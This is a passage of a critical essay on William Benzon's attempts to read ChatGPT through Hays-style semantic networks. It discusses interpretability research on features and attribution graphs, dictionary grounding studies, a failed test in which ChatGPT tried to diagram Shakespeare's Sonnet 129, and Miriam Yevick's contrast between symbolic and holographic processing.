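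Benzon can use cognitive networks to interpret ChatGPT without claiming that it contains labelled nodes and links, because he relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, which is what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Hays had explained the difference with a bicycle. A blueprint describes the assembled bicycle, but a mechanic also needs the skill to put the parts together in order, and may never have seen the blueprint. Likewise, a linguist can write a grammar for a speaker whose brain doesn't physically contain one. Benzon wants to write something like a grammar for the way ChatGPT handles stories and definitions. He thinks it would also help researchers who study the model's parameters, since they need some idea of what they are looking for.

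He adds an argument from David Marr, who studied vision and held that one can describe an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries it out. Benzon's example is a word processor. Its designers describe its functions in a document, programmers implement them in code, and the code changes voltages in a chip. Nobody could work out how the word processor works from the voltages alone. Benzon therefore thinks a description of ChatGPT's competence would be worth having even if researchers understood every parameter.

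This is a good defence of studying behaviour, but it doesn't support Benzon's claim that some of ChatGPT's parameters represent frames. If a grammar needn't be physically present in a speaker, then a network that fits ChatGPT's answers needn't correspond to anything in its parameters. Evidence for his claim has to come from inside the model. The word processor also differs importantly from ChatGPT, because its designers wrote the document first and built the program to match, whereas nobody designed the way ChatGPT handles charity. Several networks might fit the same answers, and Benzon's tests give no means of choosing between them.

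ChatGPT's answers may instead have come from training text that already contained definitions of justice and charity, stories about both, and discussions that connect the two. Benzon accepted this explanation for Plato. But in an exchange on the Humanist mailing list, *death of the author 2.0 continued* (Rovira and Benzon, 2022), he argued that his readers would credit a student who passed the same tests with a basic, workmanlike understanding of justice, and asked by what "behavioral criterion" they could deny it to ChatGPT. One reply is that a teacher knows roughly what a student has read, whereas a question that is new to the student may be very familiar to a system trained on a large part of the internet.

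How much this rival explanation weakens Benzon's account depends on what ChatGPT learned from the text. Benzon would be wrong about the frames if it had merely stored passages and repeated them, but that can't explain how it handled stories he had just made up, or how it repaired only the unjust part of the rescuer's story. If it learned regularities that it can apply to new people and events, the rival explanation is mostly an account of where the frames came from. It's unclear how general those regularities are. ChatGPT might keep track of who gave what to whom and why, or it might rely on the words that usually appear in stories about charity. One could test this with a story that is full of words like "kindness" and "generosity" but in which the giver secretly expects a favour. Today's models would very likely recognise that this isn't charity. That would be good evidence that they track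 the pattern of giving rather than the words, though it wouldn't show that a Hays network is the right way to describe that pattern.

### Concepts and the links between them

By 2024 researchers could look for such patterns inside a model. A team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, identified features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which are directions in the model's internal activity that go with recognisable concepts. Many of these features responded both to abstract discussion of a concept and to concrete examples of it. Benzon said he would have expected that, since "justice" has to cover both definitions and stories. But he was bothered that the work gave no sense of the model as capturing relationships between words. He worried that talk of features encourages people to treat them as things, and he recalled Walter Freeman's warning that in a system as complex as a brain, one is bound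 to find some neurons with odd responses. He said he wasn't sure exactly what his misgiving was.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) have since answered part of this question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how features in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, affect one another. They first built a more interpretable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the links show which features influence which. They tested the graph by changing the activity of features in the original model.

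One prompt was a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". These results showed that the model used the route through Texas, though it also had a shortcut to the answer.

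Another experiment comes closer to what Benzon was asking for. The model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues found features for "small" and separate features for finding an opposite. When they swapped the opposite features for synonym features, the model produced a synonym of "small" in the right language. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". So they could change the relation without changing the word, much as one could relabel a link in Hays's diagrams.

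An attribution graph still differs from a Hays network in that its links carry no labels such as AGENT or "is in". They show that activity in one feature raises or lowers activity in another. In that respect the graph is closer to Benzon's 2022 notation, and the step from Texas and "capital" to "Austin" looks somewhat like one of his AND nodes. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so it describes what Chomsky calls performance, whereas Benzon wants a description of competence.

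Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried with this method, and they chose to present successes. The antonym features seem to work by changing the model's attention, which moves information between words. The method takes attention as given, so they couldn't see this crucial step in finding an opposite. They showed that the relation is separable from the word, but not fully how the model applies it. Charity is also much harder than opposites, because it involves two people, an act and the absence of a motive.

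Work by Lindsey and colleagues also weakens one of Benzon's arguments. ChatGPT gave detailed reasons for calling the blacksmith's story an example of justice, and Benzon took them as a sign that it knew how to apply a definition to a case. But a model can give good reasons that don't describe how it reached its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. Inside the model, one path had estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit.

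Outsiders can now do this kind of work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws attribution graphs for popular models whose parameters are public. Someone could give such a model two versions of a charity story, with the giver and receiver swapped, and look for features that follow the role rather than the name. That would test Benzon's frames much more directly than another conversation with ChatGPT.

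### Thinking, meaning and the dictionary

After about two months with ChatGPT, Benzon believed the old philosophical arguments that machines can't think, but he couldn't reconcile them with ChatGPT's behaviour, which looked a lot like thinking. He decided to set the word "thinking" aside. He argued that comparing ChatGPT to monkeys at typewriters doesn't explain why its answers are coherent, and that saying it thinks doesn't explain how it produces them. In his view, "thinking" is an everyday term with no technical definition, and denying that a machine thinks doesn't identify anything people do that the machine doesn't. He came to much the same view of "meaning", which he thought people use mostly to keep score in arguments about how close machines are to human intelligence.

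Benzon is right that neither word tells an engineer what to build or where to look. But his own theory raises a substantive question about meaning, because a system that has only words lacks the perception and movement on which Hays based his network. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem, and points out that a dictionary helps only someone who has already learned some words in another way.

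Harnad and his colleagues worked out how many words a reader must already know to learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014), they treated four English dictionaries as networks, with a link from each word to every word it helps to define. They removed the words that define nothing, then the words that defined only those, and so on, until about 10 per cent of the dictionary remained. They then searched the remaining words for the smallest set from which a reader could learn all the others by definition. The set has to include at least one word from every circle of definitions, because a reader who knows none of the words in a circle can't learn any of them from their definitions. ChatGPT had given Benzon a small circle when it defined groups as "collections of individuals" and a collection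 as "a grouping of objects".

The smallest sets contained about 1 per cent of each dictionary's words, or 373 and 452 in the two smaller dictionaries and roughly 1,100 and 1,400 in the larger ones. Each dictionary has a great many such sets. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues assumed that people ground some words in perception, and calculated how few would be enough. They didn't test which words people learn that way, so Benzon goes beyond their evidence when he cites the study as a finding that most words get their meaning from a small number of words with sensorimotor definitions.

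The evidence on concreteness gives the assumption only mild support. Picard, Lord and colleagues found in *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) that the words in the smallest sets are more concrete than the rest of the dictionary, and that people learn them earlier. In the 2014 study, though, at least half of each set came from a central group of words that are no more concrete on average than the rest. Both the counting and the comparison also leave out how the words in a definition relate to each other, which Hays considered essential. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues treated each definition as an unordered collection of words, which would erase the difference between the person who gives and the person who receives.

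Even with these reservations, the study supports both sides of the argument about language models. It suggests that a system could in principle learn nearly all of a vocabulary from other words, which Benzon finds significant because language models learn from words. It also means that a model trained only on text has all the circular definitions but nothing outside language to ground any of the words in them. Benzon limits his doubts to such models and accepts that systems with other kinds of input from the physical world are a different case. If the count is roughly right, those systems would need to ground only several hundred to a couple of thousand words, and could learn a word like "charity" from other words, as Hays thought people do.

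## What ChatGPT could not do: drawing the network for a sonnet, 2025–2026

In the tests on justice and charity, ChatGPT only had to use abstract concepts. In June 2025 Benzon uploaded Sonnet 129, the poem he had modelled in the 1970s, and asked ChatGPT to set out the concepts behind it as a plausible semantic network. He later explained in *Teaching AIs how to draw semantic network diagrams, and other things* (2026) that he chose this task because people can learn it without being geniuses. He wanted to temper the hype that language models had already reached human-level general intelligence.

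In *ChatGPT tries to create a semantic network model for Shakespeare’s Sonnet 129*, Benzon reports that ChatGPT failed, as he had expected. It commented sensibly on semantic networks, and when he asked for important researchers in the field, it named ten, all familiar to him. It could also draw, but it couldn't turn its comments into diagrams, and he thought the results weren't even superficially plausible.

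The session went from the whole poem to the final couplet, the hunter simile and the word "spirit". Benzon's own model gives an idea of what he was looking for in each:

- **The couplet.** Benzon gave "all this" a node of its own and tied it to the whole story of lust with a special metalingual link. A diagram that merely joined *world*, *know* and *lust* would have the right words and miss the point.
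- **The simile.** Benzon finds the hunter a counterpart in the couplet, where the world's knowledge stands outside the story of lust much as the hunter stands outside the animal's. He admits that the match is only rough.
- **"Spirit".** In the first line the word can mean semen. It can also mean the spirits through which, Elizabethans believed, the soul governed the body, and then the line is about reason losing control. One word has to lead to two different parts of the network.

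Few people would get all of this without help. If Benzon held ChatGPT to this standard, he was asking it to do the work of a trained specialist.

### Three months with Hays

Benzon explains the failure by drawing on his own training, in which Hays corrected his diagrams each week. He began with Hays's textbook, *Mechanisms of Language*, and learned to draw the kinds of diagram in its chapters on cognition and perception. By the end of the three months, he knew the system well enough to propose a new type of link and state when to use it. He says he didn't really understand the published research until then.

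Benzon's argument is roughly that ChatGPT had read plenty about semantic networks but had never learned to make them as he had, by drawing diagrams and hearing why they didn't work. Reading finished papers hadn't been enough for him either. ChatGPT could talk about the models but couldn't make one, which to Benzon meant that it hadn't really understood what it had read.

The comparison is good, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Benzon draws. By his own account, he would have failed this test in his first week with Hays. Any intelligent beginner would probably fail it too, so ChatGPT's failure doesn't show that a language model couldn't learn the skill. Benzon attributes the failure to a lack of "embodied, interactive learning", and compares diagramming to woodworking or playing an instrument. His story about Hays is good evidence for the interactive part, but it has very little to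 do with having a body, since a teacher could give much the same corrections in writing.

ChatGPT may not have seen many finished diagrams. The content of this research is largely in its diagrams, and a system that learns mainly from text may get only the prose. Someone who had read only the words of Benzon's 1976 article would find it hard to draw another diagram like the ones in it.

The failure may also have more mundane causes. ChatGPT might have produced a reasonable set of links but drawn them badly, which Benzon could have checked by asking for the links as a plain list. It may not have identified the notation he wanted, because "semantic network" covers many. The result may also have depended on the model, since ChatGPT offered several in June 2025, and some were much better than others at problems with many steps.

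The test also consisted of one session, judged by one person, who had made the reference model and expected ChatGPT to fail. His verdict may still be right, since he is one of the few people qualified to give it, and some diagrams are bad enough that anyone trained in the notation could tell. But the test compared ChatGPT's output from one conversation with diagrams that had taken dozens of sheets of drafts.

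### Graphs that models can produce

Other researchers have tested language models on simpler graphs of meaning, and some of the results count against Benzon's explanation. Ho (2025), in *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, used a notation that, like Hays's, joins concepts by labelled links. Ho fine-tuned four language models, meaning he trained them further, to turn sentences into graphs. They did about as well as the best specialised systems. LLaMA-3.2 was best at capturing the meaning, and Phi-3.5 was best at producing well-formed graphs.

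Fine-tuning of this kind shows a model sentences paired with their finished graphs, without drafts or explanations of mistakes. So a model can learn one sort of meaning diagram from finished work alone, provided it sees many such pairs.

Models do worse without such training. *Scoring Both Directions* (2026) gave two Anthropic models three examples of a formal notation for meaning and tested whether they could translate sentences into it. They did so unreliably, and neither more examples nor more time to reason fixed this. They were better at translating the notation into sentences. This is a bit like Benzon's finding that ChatGPT could discuss networks it couldn't build. It also suggests that telling ChatGPT which notation to use, with a few samples, might not have been enough.

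A sonnet is much harder than either task. A graph of one sentence can record who does what to whom, but in Sonnet 129 the reader has to connect a pronoun in line 13 with the twelve lines before it. Several 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, scored between 94 and 97 per cent on NC Bench's *Relationship tree*, which requires a model to extract a tree of family and other relationships from a longer passage of literary prose. That task is also far easier than the sonnet, because it has a fixed correct answer and the model doesn't have to decide what kinds of thing belong in the diagram.

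Nobody appears to have repeated the sonnet test on the models of late 2026, which are so much more capable than those of June 2025 that Benzon's result doesn't show what they can do. Repeating it would take little effort. The tester should ask for a list of links as well as a picture, run the test several times, and mix the results with networks drawn by human beginners so that the judge doesn't know which ones the model drew.

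### How to teach the skill

In January 2026 Benzon discussed with ChatGPT how an AI system might learn to draw the diagrams, and published ChatGPT's summary of the conversation. Under the plan, the system would draw a diagram, an expert would criticise it, as Hays had done for Benzon, and the system would try again. The system would have to handle images as well as text. Ideally, it would also train on records of past revisions, to learn how to repair a bad diagram as well as what a good one looks like.

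Benzon thinks a learner acquires many matches between pieces of language and pieces of diagram, along with a critic's sense of whether the whole is coherent. He suggested that AI systems might, in the distant future, know the skill well enough to teach it to each other. He did not report trying to carry out the plan or running a new test.

The plan seems workable, but teachers would be hard to find, since probably few people still know Hays's notation well enough to correct somebody else's diagrams. Ho's results suggest that a large collection of finished diagrams might replace much of the teaching, but somebody would have to draw those too.

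Benzon's larger ambition is to extract a network from the language model itself. He believes that models wouldn't work so well unless something like a cognitive network were already spread through their parameters. He thinks it would be madness to have armies of people write a gigantic semantic network by hand, though Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has suggested investing heavily in handwritten symbolic models. Benzon would rather have researchers change one thing in a prompt, see what else changes in the answer, and piece the network together from many such results. They could write networks by hand for a few small subjects and use those to check the method. He expects this to take many laboratories at least a generation.

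ChatGPT's failure to draw the network for a sonnet in June 2025 is hardly evidence that it has no such network inside it. People speak English fluently without being able to write its grammar, and a model could likewise have a network that it can't describe. Equally, a model that learned to draw good diagrams might have learned only that, without having the network they show.

### Chess, language and Miriam Yevick

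The January conversation ended with a hybrid design in which a neural network would suggest links and a system of explicit rules would check them. Benzon's reason for wanting both comes from the mathematician Miriam Yevick, from whom he and Hays took their contrast between descriptions and impressions of the whole.

Yevick worked out the contrast for optical patterns in a 1975 article, "Holographic or Fourier Logic". A holographic filter in effect slides a stored pattern across a new one and measures how well they overlap at every position. A match shows up as a bright spot. Suppose the pattern is a straight row of ten evenly spaced dots. If a copy shifts by one dot, nine of the ten still coincide, so the spot is blurred. If the dots are scattered irregularly, the same small shift leaves almost no overlap, so the spot is sharp. The row is easier to describe in words, though, because it takes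 only a few, while the scattered dots need ten separate positions.

*Miriam Yevick on why both symbols and networks are necessary* quotes at length a 1978 comment in which Yevick concluded that simple objects, such as rectangles, are easiest to identify by description, and complex ones, such as Chinese characters, by holographic recognition. This is a difference of degree, but she also made a stronger claim, that minds need both modes to communicate or do formal mathematics. Her evidence was that proofs of Gödel's theorem use numerals both as marks one can point to and as objects generated by a rule.

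Benzon extends the idea from patterns to whole subjects. Benzon (2024) describes the "geometric footprint" of chess as small and well defined, and that of language as large and poorly defined because so many words get their meaning from the physical world. In *Computation, Chess, and Language in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that chess therefore suits step-by-step symbolic processing, while language belongs to a world that needs neural processing. He says AI researchers began with symbols and moved to neural networks without recognising that the kind of processing has to fit the kind of world.

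*Three Principles of Intelligence (That Aren't Principles of Computation)* (2026), an article in that working paper, contains the fullest version of the contrast. Claude 4.5 drafted it after several days of conversation with Benzon. There are about 10^120 possible games of chess, but a program can still represent any position in symbols, list the legal moves and search through them. Nobody can list all the possible images of a dog. The article also uses "embodiment" more exactly than Benzon did when he explained the sonnet test, to mean that a mind has to work with limited resources in a complicated physical world. A deer, for instance, can't survive with a visual system that uses more energy than the deer can find.

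The contrast is imperfect because Yevick compared ways of identifying an object, and choosing a chess move is a different problem. Although the board is simple, judging which player has the better position is hard. AlphaZero, which *What Miriam Yevick Saw* presents as a hybrid, searches through moves with a symbolic procedure and judges positions with a neural network. The strongest chess programs on phones now also combine the two.

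Language doesn't fit neatly on the other side either. Yevick called description "quasi-linguistic", which puts sentences themselves with the sequential mode, while Benzon puts language with the complex objects because of what sentences are about. He and Hays had earlier placed language somewhere between the two modes, which still seems the better view.

Benzon's claims also became stronger during his conversations with Claude. In his introduction to the working paper, he says that each kind of processing is the most efficient for its kind of object, which is close to what Yevick wrote. By April, in the dialogue *LLMs, the nature of language as a computational object* (2026), he called both kinds logically necessary and referred to "Yevick's proof". Claude agreed, and added that no amount of engineering could overcome the distinction. But Yevick called the 1975 model "tentative" in her abstract,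 and a result about which method is more convenient for optical patterns can't establish what every possible mind must contain.

One of the article's claims about technology is already out of date. Claude wrote that a phone can run a chess program good enough to beat Garry Kasparov but can't run a language model at the level of GPT-4, because language models still need massive data centres. According to O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 family includes a reasoning model that runs on iPhones and Android phones. That doesn't show that the model matches GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and a model that small probably stores fewer facts. But running a trained language model doesn't require a data centre. Chess at Kasparov's level needed a room-sized machine in 1997 and later moved to the phone, and language models seem to be going the same way.

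Benzon thinks the transformer, the design behind current language models, isn't sufficient by itself. In April 2026, Claude told him that the models were weak at spatial reasoning because of their architecture and that scaling wouldn't fix this. Models have since become much better at visual and spatial puzzles, although perception is still one of their weaker points. But their makers have also changed the training and added tools, so the improvement doesn't settle whether scaling alone would have been enough.

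Benzon could also point to models writing out their reasoning and using external memory, which he takes as signs that neural systems need symbolic processing. This makes his position harder to refute but also less informative. Ho's models are neural networks with no separate symbolic part, and they learned to produce graphs with labelled links. If that counts as symbolic processing, a neural network can acquire the second mode through training, and Yevick's distinction gives no reason to expect that scaling will fail. If it doesn't count, Benzon needs to say what a system would have to do that these models can't.
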